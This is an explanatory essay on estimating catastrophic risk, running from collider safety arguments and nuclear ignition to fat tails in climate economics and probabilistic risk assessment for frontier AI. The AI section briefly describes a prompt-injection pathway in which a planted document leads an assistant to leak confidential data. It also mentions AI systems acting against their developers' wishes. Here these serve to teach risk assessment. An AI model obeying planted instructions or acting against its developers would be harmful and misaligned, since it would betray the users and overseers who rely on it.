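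Calculating the expected loss often obscures what matters about a catastrophe, but here it revealed a danger that the small probability had made easy to overlook. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". He gave no good reason in the remark Kent quotes. Physicists had the better objection that one in 50 million was an upper bound, not an estimate, and Kent himself stressed that it was consistent with a true risk of zero. The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their comments about safety margins and wrote in the revised paper that the bounds were not "central to the argument for safety", relying instead on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets were impossible to make.

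Kent accepted that this argument might be defensible, but Brookhaven had publicised a different one. He understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of that original version. He tests an upper bound on risk by asking whether one would go ahead knowing that the true risk was that high. If not, something else has to justify the experiment. At RHIC, that was a set of theoretical arguments to which nobody had assigned a probability.

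Kent's own standard was extremely strict. British rules for nuclear waste limited the risk of natural events that might kill about five people to one in a million a year. Scaling this up to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year (one in a million billion), and counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². Kent conceded that this leaves out the benefits of the research. It is also hard to see what observation could establish that a risk is so small. Some officials preferred to compare the risk from RHIC with the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year, but Kent did not see why that unavoidable danger should excuse adding another.

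### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a very small probability in a safety report. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is the chance of X if A is true, written P(X | A). But the argument may also be unsound. Those two cases cover every possibility and cannot both hold, so the total chance of disaster is the sum of the chances in each:

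P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report claims a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very good, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then disaster has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000001001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's own figure smaller would barely change the total, and even a proof that disaster is impossible would only set the first term to zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. No reader could be nearly that confident that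 the reasoning is free of mistakes.

Model error of this size matters much less for ordinary risks. Adding one in a million to a reactor's estimated meltdown rate of one in 20,000 a year would raise the rate by about 2 per cent.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Wilczek's argument for dismissing black holes also failed in its theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how later work in string theory undermined it, although this affected only whether colliders could make black holes, not whether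 the black holes would be dangerous.

The RHIC review also had a flaw in its reasoning. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if planets were often destroyed, observers would still find themselves on one that had survived. They corrected for this using other evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

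### Where the two extra numbers come from

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular safety argument is flawed, so Ord and colleagues start from the share of medical papers that journals retract. The raw rate is about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

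Kent's own paper on the careless treatment of risk bounds provides another example. The journal version gave the most cautious Brookhaven bound as twice its real value, and Kent corrected it only in 2015, after someone queried the figure. The error did not affect his conclusion.

Most errors are probably like that, which makes it even harder to choose the formula's other number, the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. That chance depends on whether "unsound" includes every slip, in which case flaws are common but very few leave the world in danger, or only errors that would remove the reason for thinking the experiment safe, which are rarer but more serious. Retraction rates cover errors of many kinds, so using them for the chance of a flaw while assuming the worst kind for the chance of disaster gives too high a total. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, yet their corrected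 limit was lower than the earlier one from supernovae.

The result depends enormously on these choices. With 6.5 billion people, the world's population when Ord and colleagues were writing, it varies like this:

| Chance that the argument fails | Chance of disaster if it fails | Added risk | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
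| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster if the argument did fail would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and say that the existing report should not be treated as final.

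That seems too demanding for strangelets. If the supernova argument failed, all four of the unlikely conditions would still have to hold for anyone to be in danger, and a physicist could reasonably put the chance of that far below 0.15 per cent. But another physicist's judgement might differ by a factor of a thousand. The formula therefore shows that a reader should not simply accept the figure of one in a billion, but it is of little help in finding a replacement precise enough to decide whether to switch on the machine.

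A common objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel. This answer works for pencils, but it requires someone to decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, and the strangelet is a borderline case.

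### What a second argument adds

A second safety argument can still hold if the first one fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the added risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

As with a reactor's cooling pumps, the benefit shrinks if the failures share a cause. If a tenth of each argument's chance of failure comes from an assumption common to both, they fail together about one time in 10,000 and the added risk is one in 10 million. Kent warned that the theoretical arguments about RHIC and the cosmic-ray bounds were linked in this way, because physicists needed theory to derive the bounds. The chance of disaster should also rise with each argument that fails, since each failure removes a reason to think the experiment harmless.

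In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN physicists Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) combined several arguments about black holes at the LHC. They began with natural collisions. Cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth often enough to repeat the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times. The difference in speed between the products of natural and man-made collisions matters here too, so they added further arguments.

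Physicists expected any microscopic black hole to disappear almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most of them accept but no experiment has directly detected. If the black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and neutral, which would require a further departure from known physics.

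The last argument covers even that case. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated how fast such an object would grow. In some theories, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. In the others, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs that are billions of years old. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection has less force here, because people on Earth would survive to notice that distant stars were missing.

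This case is much stronger than a single tiny probability, because the evidence from white dwarfs does not depend on Hawking being right. The case is not fully independent, since Mangano helped write both papers and CERN's management had commissioned the review. The argument also has to be repeated for more powerful machines, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

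### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists had faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller, who was working on the theory of the atomic bomb, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, the whole atmosphere would burn.

A fusion fire could spread through the air only if the hot air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as light radiated by its electrons. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and the group soon decided that there was no danger. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs exploded. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react. Even so, losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the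 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. With a much bigger bomb, the electrons would lose still more energy to the light passing through the hot air.

The three physicists gave no numerical probability, but they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work. Yet in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the bomb if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then alive, about 2.3 billion people, would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number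 up and that it was far too large.

Bomb designers got a related calculation badly wrong in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had treated lithium-7, one of the ingredients, as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The ignition argument was better protected against such a mistake because it came with a stated margin, so a critic could ask how large an error would overturn the conclusion.

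In September 2026, writers on AI used the episode to criticise warnings of human extinction. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the physicists as a model of discipline and objects that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice seems tolerable. In *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, published in Diario Las Américas, the columnist Mookie Tenembaum argues that physicists could calculate the mechanism Teller feared, whereas the path from a capable AI system to extinction is a chain of unquantified hypotheses. He expects the real harm to come, as at Castle Bravo, from someone wrongly treating a minor ingredient as inert.

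Both are right that the severity of an outcome is no evidence that it is likely, and Tenembaum's point about mechanisms is strong. But the wartime calculation was an argument for safety. The people who wanted to set off the bomb had to show that the air would not burn, and by Tenembaum's own account nobody agreed to a test until they had. If nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, that weakens the confident forecasts of doom, but it also leaves developers without the kind of assurance the physicists had.

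The probabilities given for an AI disaster also differ in kind from those in collider reports. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities of vast losses count, they will forbid almost anything, and answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Model error also has a different effect on such estimates, because doubt about a guess of 50 per cent can move it a long way in either direction, whereas doubt about a collider report can only push a figure of one in a billion upwards.

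## Climate catastrophe: when the average loss cannot be pinned down

Greenhouse gases are already warming the planet, so nobody can argue that they are harmless, as physicists could of a collider. Governments have to decide how much to spend on limiting the damage. Economists usually use cost-benefit analysis, comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the harm the cuts would prevent. Both are uncertain, so economists, like reactor analysts, run a computer model thousands of times and average the results. In most runs the harm is moderate, but in a few it is catastrophic, and the average may depend mainly on those few.

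### Fat tails

Suppose that every disaster of some kind causes a loss of at least 1, measured in billions of euros, and that the chance of a loss greater than x is:

P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

This is a Pareto distribution. It has a fat tail, meaning that losses become rarer so slowly as they get larger that extreme ones can dominate the average. The smaller a is, the fatter the tail. If a is greater than 1, the mean loss is a/(a − 1).

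| a | Chance of a loss above 10 | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 in a million | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 8% | 1 in 2,000 | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |

When a is 1, each tenfold range of losses (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) adds 2.3 to the mean, so the total grows without limit. When a is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

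No real loss is infinite, so an analyst might count every loss above some cap N as N. When a is 1, the mean is then 1 + ln N, which is 7.9 for a cap of 1,000, 14.8 for a cap of a million and 21.7 for a cap of a billion. The analyst cannot work out the right cap from past disasters if none has come close to it, so the mean depends on which cap the analyst chooses.

The average is hard to estimate even when it is finite. If a is 1.1, half of the average comes from losses above about 1,000, which only one disaster in 2,000 causes. Records of 500 disasters would probably include none that bad, and the average calculated from them would tend to be about half the true value. Fitting a curve to the records does not help much. With 100 disasters, a statistician can estimate a only to within about 0.2, so an estimate of 1.1 is consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3, and therefore with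 an average anywhere from about 4 to infinity.

There is also no typical disaster to plan for, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out. If a is 1.1, a loss that has passed 10 has a 47 per cent chance of passing 20, and a loss that has passed 1,000 has the same chance of passing 2,000.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may be a case of this kind. He began with climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, thought it was probably between 2 and 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman combined 22 studies and made a rough allowance for methane that warming might release from frozen soils and the seabed. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of at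 least 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of at least 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude". His theorem does not depend on them, though they would be harder to defend since the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

The theorem starts from what people can learn from limited data. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, and analysts know its mean and spread. The chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this raises the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean to about 1 in 3,700. More observations make the tail thinner, but no matter how many there are, the far end of the tail still declines like a Pareto tail rather than a bell curve.

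Weitzman combined this with a standard utility function, which measures how much good a given amount of consumption does. One version is U = −1/C, where C is consumption. Cutting consumption from 1 to 1/100 lowers utility from −1 to −100, and utility has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero. In his model, consumption shrinks exponentially as the climate shock grows. The harm therefore grows exponentially while its probability falls much more slowly, so expected utility is minus infinity.

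Strictly, he proved the theorem for marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption. Average marginal utility is infinite, so people today should apparently give up almost everything to leave slightly more for a future that might be ruined.

Instead of recommending this, Weitzman set a minimum for consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance that civilisation ends. This removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on how much people value civilisation, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. If people value civilisation at 100 times consumption per person, his formula implies that they should pay 33 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk. This rises to 83 per cent at 1,000 times and 98 per cent at 10,000 times.

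### Two curves and two damage formulas

Weitzman later called the infinity a "side show" in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). His main concern was that small modelling choices could change the result completely. He illustrated this with two curves for climate sensitivity, both with a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

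| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed curve (Pareto) | Thin-tailed curve (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, and there are no observations at that temperature to choose between them. But a is about 3 for the fat-tailed curve, so the average climate sensitivity is finite on both. Whether the average harm is finite also depends on how much damage each degree does and how bad people consider that damage.

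Estimates of the damage vary just as widely. In DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, 10°C of warming would cost 19 per cent of world output. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman thought this estimate of the damage far too low, although he conceded that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such temperatures. The last time the planet was that warm, alligators lived near the North Pole. He also cited research finding that with 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill a healthy person within about six hours.

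Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, used a formula in which consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its level without warming after T degrees of warming. At 10°C, the formula gives a loss of 91 per cent.

### What Nordhaus disputed

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) thought that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions but that his theorem applied only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) examined those conditions in more detail.

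He objected first to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this function, people should pay even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of −1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate a tiny chance of disaster when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also objected to the tail, because physics may limit how sensitive the climate can be. He used 400,000 years of ice-core records to calculate an upper bound of about 11°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and proposed ignoring anything above 12°C. He also thought Weitzman had combined the 22 studies wrongly, by averaging their extreme values instead of pooling the evidence first. Weitzman (2009) answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that the studies used different models, so pooling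 them as if they were repeated measurements would make the tail too thin. He added that a limit on temperature would not solve the main problem he had raised, because the harm at that temperature could still be enormous.

A fat tail does not by itself make the average loss infinite. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below 1/x of its normal level is x^(−a). With the utility function −1/C, the loss of utility is proportional to x, so the average loss is finite if a is greater than 1. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion, η, which is 2 for this function. In general, expected utility is finite if η is less than a + 1, and expected marginal utility is finite if η is less than a.

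To estimate *a*, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the ten-year periods. He estimated *a* at around 4 for most disasters and around 2.3 for the worst. Taking *a* as 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which he thought was higher than people's observed risk aversion.

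The margin is smaller than this suggests. The threshold for η is 4 for expected utility, but it is 3 for marginal utility, which is the subject of Weitzman's theorem. If a is 2.3, the marginal-utility threshold is also 2.3, and Pindyck regards both 2 and 3 as ordinary values for η. The data are also thin at the extreme, where the worst observations all come from Liberia. A country in collapse can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which would not be possible in a worldwide collapse.

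Nordhaus's most useful objection may be that the theorem leaves out policy. A government needs to know how much a measure would reduce the expected harm, rather than how large the harm is. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice.

### How much depends on the cap

Pindyck, like Nordhaus, thought marginal utility should have a limit. He compared a fat-tailed distribution of warming with a thin-tailed one, each with about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C, and assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. With an η of 2, his formulas give the following values for expected marginal utility, which would be 1 without any warming.

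| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

Pindyck was right that a cap removes the infinity, and that a thin tail can give a higher figure than a fat one. But the table also supports Weitzman. With a thin tail, raising the cap above 10°C hardly changes the result, whereas with a fat tail, raising it from 10 to 20°C increases the result by more than 60 per cent. An economist would need to know which tail is right and where to put the cap.

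Both sides accept a weaker claim, that the average harm is probably finite but unlikely outcomes can account for much of it. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes at least half of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely" (a probability of up to 5 per cent). He adds that most things people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in this sense. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analyses, but he wanted them to show how the results change under different assumptions about extremes. He also thought that fat tails favour deeper emission cuts, though he could not say how much deeper.

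### Expected money and expected utility

Unlike expected loss in money or deaths, expected utility can treat a loss of 100 as more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Suppose a society consumes 100 units a year and has a 1 per cent chance of falling to 10. The expected loss is 0.9 units. If the society's utility is −1/C, where C is its consumption, it should be willing to pay 8.3 units to remove the risk, about nine times the expected loss. So the complaint that averages ignore the severity of a catastrophe applies to expected money or deaths, and much less to expected utility, though some other objections apply to both.

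One of these is that nobody knows the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg showed why the difference might matter. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black, most people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". If they thought red more likely than black, they should have chosen "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, and no utility function can explain them either, because every bet has the same prize.

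A defender of expected utility can say that these people are making a mistake. A person who dislikes the unknown mixture could toss a coin to decide between black and yellow, which gives a one in three chance of winning, the same as red. Weitzman also thought that analysing catastrophes might not require a separate dislike of unknown odds, because uncertainty about the spread already fattens the tail and lowers expected utility. Both replies still require the analyst to settle on some probabilities, and a coin toss cannot balance competing estimates of what happens after 10°C of warming the way it balances two colours in an urn.

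In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory that allows more caution than expected utility does. If an option has two possible outcomes, and the chance of the better one is p, its value is:

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. Someone who cares more about the worst case might use r(p) = p². A 1 per cent chance of disaster then counts as 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. This can be reasonable for a person who gets only one chance, but critics say it leads to odd behaviour over a series of choices, including refusing free information that could improve a decision. For climate policy, doubling the weight of a disaster is also a small adjustment when estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 20,000.

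### Ruin

An average can also mislead when a single loss makes recovery impossible. Suppose many gamblers each start with €100 and repeatedly bet everything on a game that triples the stake nine times in ten and otherwise takes it all. After 20 rounds, their average wealth is about €42 billion, but 88 per cent of them have nothing. Humanity is like a single gambler because it has no other civilisations with which to share winnings.

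This is a good objection to maximising expected money, but it doesn't work against expected utility if the calculation covers the whole series of bets and counts ruin as bad enough. Someone with the utility function −1/C would refuse the first round.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a paper on pandemics, rejects traditional cost-benefit analysis where averages are unreliable. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that doubts about a model should make people more cautious when ruin is possible, because more uncertainty means a higher chance of extreme outcomes. So someone who distrusts climate models has a reason to want lower emissions.

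This argument works well when only one option could lead to ruin, but less well when every option could. Uncertainty about the climate includes uncertainty about how it would respond to artificial cooling. Weitzman therefore wanted economists to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of each proposed solution, including the chance that buried carbon dioxide escapes.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

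Nordhaus's asteroid is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism. A fanatical view ranks a tiny chance of something good enough above any certain benefit, however large. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. You hardly believe him, but he can always raise the offer until handing it over has the higher expected value. The fanaticism objection applies to maximising expected money, expected lives or any unbounded utility function.

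There are three main replies, and each has a drawback. The first is to put a limit on utility, so that no promise can be large enough to make up for a tiny enough probability. But near the limit, saving a further billion lives counts for almost nothing. The second is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, say one in 100,000. But then a government could ignore 1,000 separate one-in-a-million risks that together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster. Weitzman thought such cut-offs arbitrary because they set small, uncertain probabilities to exactly zero. The third is to accept fanaticism, as some philosophers do because they find the alternatives worse.

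We do not need to settle this for climate change, because the disputed probabilities are mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, and people routinely pay to avoid risks of that size. The possibility that the argument itself is wrong, which mattered so much for colliders, also keeps the chance of a climate disaster well above the level where Pascal's mugging becomes a serious worry.

### Four rules for one decision

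The table below uses invented numbers for a government choosing a climate policy. Utility is 100 if there is no damage and no cost, and 0 if civilisation collapses. Experts' estimates of the chance that the climate turns out to be extreme range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, with an average of 1 per cent.

| Policy | Utility if mild | Utility if extreme | Expected utility at 1% | Lowest expected utility, 0.1–5% |
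|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Moderate cuts | 97 | 70 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Crash programme | 80 | 75 | 80.0 | 79.8 |

**Expected utility** favours carrying on, as does Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² (by 98.0 to 96.5). But moderate cuts are better if the chance of an extreme climate is above about 4 per cent, and some of the experts put it higher than that. The choice also depends on the value given to collapse. If collapse is worth −10,000 instead of 0, moderate cuts become better once its chance exceeds about 1 in 3,400. A large enough negative value would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any risk. Expected utility is a poor guide when these inputs are guesses and the government treats them as measurements.

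**Maximin** means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the crash programme, whose worst outcome scores 75, compared with 70 and 0 for the other policies. Maximin ignores probability, so the choice would be the same even if the chance of an extreme climate were one in a billion. People would then almost certainly give up 17 points, compared with moderate cuts, to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 5.

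A common rule for ambiguity, proposed by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, is to calculate each policy's expected utility under every plausible probability and choose the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Here the rule favours moderate cuts, but it gives great weight to the most pessimistic estimate. If the government included one expert's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of an extreme climate, the rule would select the crash programme even if everyone else put the chance at 0.1 per cent.

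**A cap on the probability of ruin** excludes any policy with more than, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing collapse. The government then picks the remaining policy with the highest expected utility, which is again moderate cuts. Official limits on tolerable risk work in a similar way. The rule works poorly when the risk is close to the cap. Suppose moderate cuts are unavailable and the chance of collapse is 0.11 per cent. The government must then choose the crash programme, giving up about 20 points to remove an expected loss of 0.11 points. At 0.09 per cent, it may carry on. If every policy exceeds the cap, the rule selects none of them.

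In this example, moderate cuts are the sensible choice for a government that cannot agree on a probability. They are only 3 points worse than the best policy if the climate is mild, and 5 points worse if it is extreme. Carrying on could be 75 points worse. Real choices may not include such a compromise, and the numbers used here make its disadvantages look small.

Carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly, which weakens the case for waiting to cut emissions until the government knows how sensitive the climate is. According to figures cited by Weitzman, if carbon dioxide reached 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution.

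## Frontier AI: putting a probability on catastrophe

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some people fear that criminals or governments will use such a system to disable power grids or make a biological weapon. Others fear that the system itself will act against its developers' wishes and that they won't be able to stop it. Climate economists disagree about the probability of the most extreme outcomes, but physics and a long temperature record help them estimate the probabilities of the rest. AI analysts have no comparable theory and hardly any record. Some have adapted the reactor engineers' method anyway, and some have modelled a single kind of harm in detail. Many more people have simply named a probability that AI will kill everyone.

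### A reactor method for a system without parts

In a reactor PRA, analysts divide the plant into components such as pumps and valves and look up how often each one fails. A neural network has no such components. New training can change its behaviour, and a capable system may fail in ways that nobody put in the fault tree. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. They still think much of the method can be used, and they have built a spreadsheet for assessing an AI system step by step.

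The assessors begin with the system's "aspects", the framework's term for its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of particular fields (such as biochemistry), the tools and access it has, and the parts of society or nature it could harm. For each aspect, they hold the others fixed and ask what would become possible if this one were as strong as it could plausibly get. They look for harm from things the system does badly, such as giving a wrong diagnosis, and from things it does too well, such as writing a convincing scam. Some of the worst cases may combine the two, as when a system plans skilfully but misses the side effects of its plan.

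Next, the assessors trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the files it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can build a pathway forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They can also consider how the harm might spread. For instance, if many hospitals use similar models, a bias in diagnosis may hurt the same group of patients in all of them.

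To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the one before. With invented numbers, suppose that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of planting the document within a year, that the assistant then obeys it 3 times in 10, and that 1 leak in 50 does serious damage:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

Test results can support individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessors can cite this as partial evidence for the second figure.

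They choose one of nine likelihood bands rather than reporting 1 in 1,700. The bands run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. In a team, members first make their own estimates, then discuss any large differences and adopt the highest estimate that remains. The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and its report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and for the whole system.

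Much of this follows nuclear practice. A scenario with a likelihood and a severity is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and the assessors record their evidence and assumptions so that other people can check them. But AI systems have no parts from which to collect failure rates. Assessors use broad bands instead of the probability distribution that a reactor analyst would calculate, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave formal error bars to future research. Assessors also sample from a wide catalogue rather than trying to list every hazard, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

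The report card also omits a central step of reactor PRA, adding up the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose one AI system has a single pathway to catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, and another has 500 independent pathways with the same chance each. The second system has about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, but both get the same maximum on the report card. A separate table counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that milder scenarios cannot dilute the worst one. That is a good reason not to average the probabilities, but it does not apply to adding them.

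Using the team's highest estimate raises the result, and leaving out scenarios lowers it. As with the Reactor Safety Study, nobody can tell which error is larger.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. People are bad at telling one very small probability from another, and estimates for events that have never happened can't be checked against records. The examples in the spreadsheet may narrow what assessors imagine. Another team might not reproduce the results, and assessors who are dishonest or not independent could ruin them. The method cannot guarantee safety or fully deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The researchers still prefer a rough estimate with reasons attached to an unexamined intuition or a bare statement that catastrophe is "plausible".

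That is a fair defence of writing the reasons down. But they also argue that, with a global catastrophe, the size of the stakes and non-trivial plausibility matter more to decisions than a precise estimate. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a one in a million chance means 8,000. Either is enough to make the risk worth studying, but precision matters a great deal when setting a budget. A government that would spend $10 million to save one life would spend up to $80 trillion to remove the first risk and up to $80 billion to remove the second.

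### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is a better subject for numbers than AI catastrophe in general, because attacks happen all the time and the police and security companies collect data on them. Security specialists also share a list of the steps in an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, sorts them under 14 headings, such as getting into a network, moving between machines and taking data out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this catalogue to model nine kinds of attack, from an amateur altering a company's invoices to espionage by a state. Nine of the 20 authors, including Murray, worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. For each kind of attack, they calculated:

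expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

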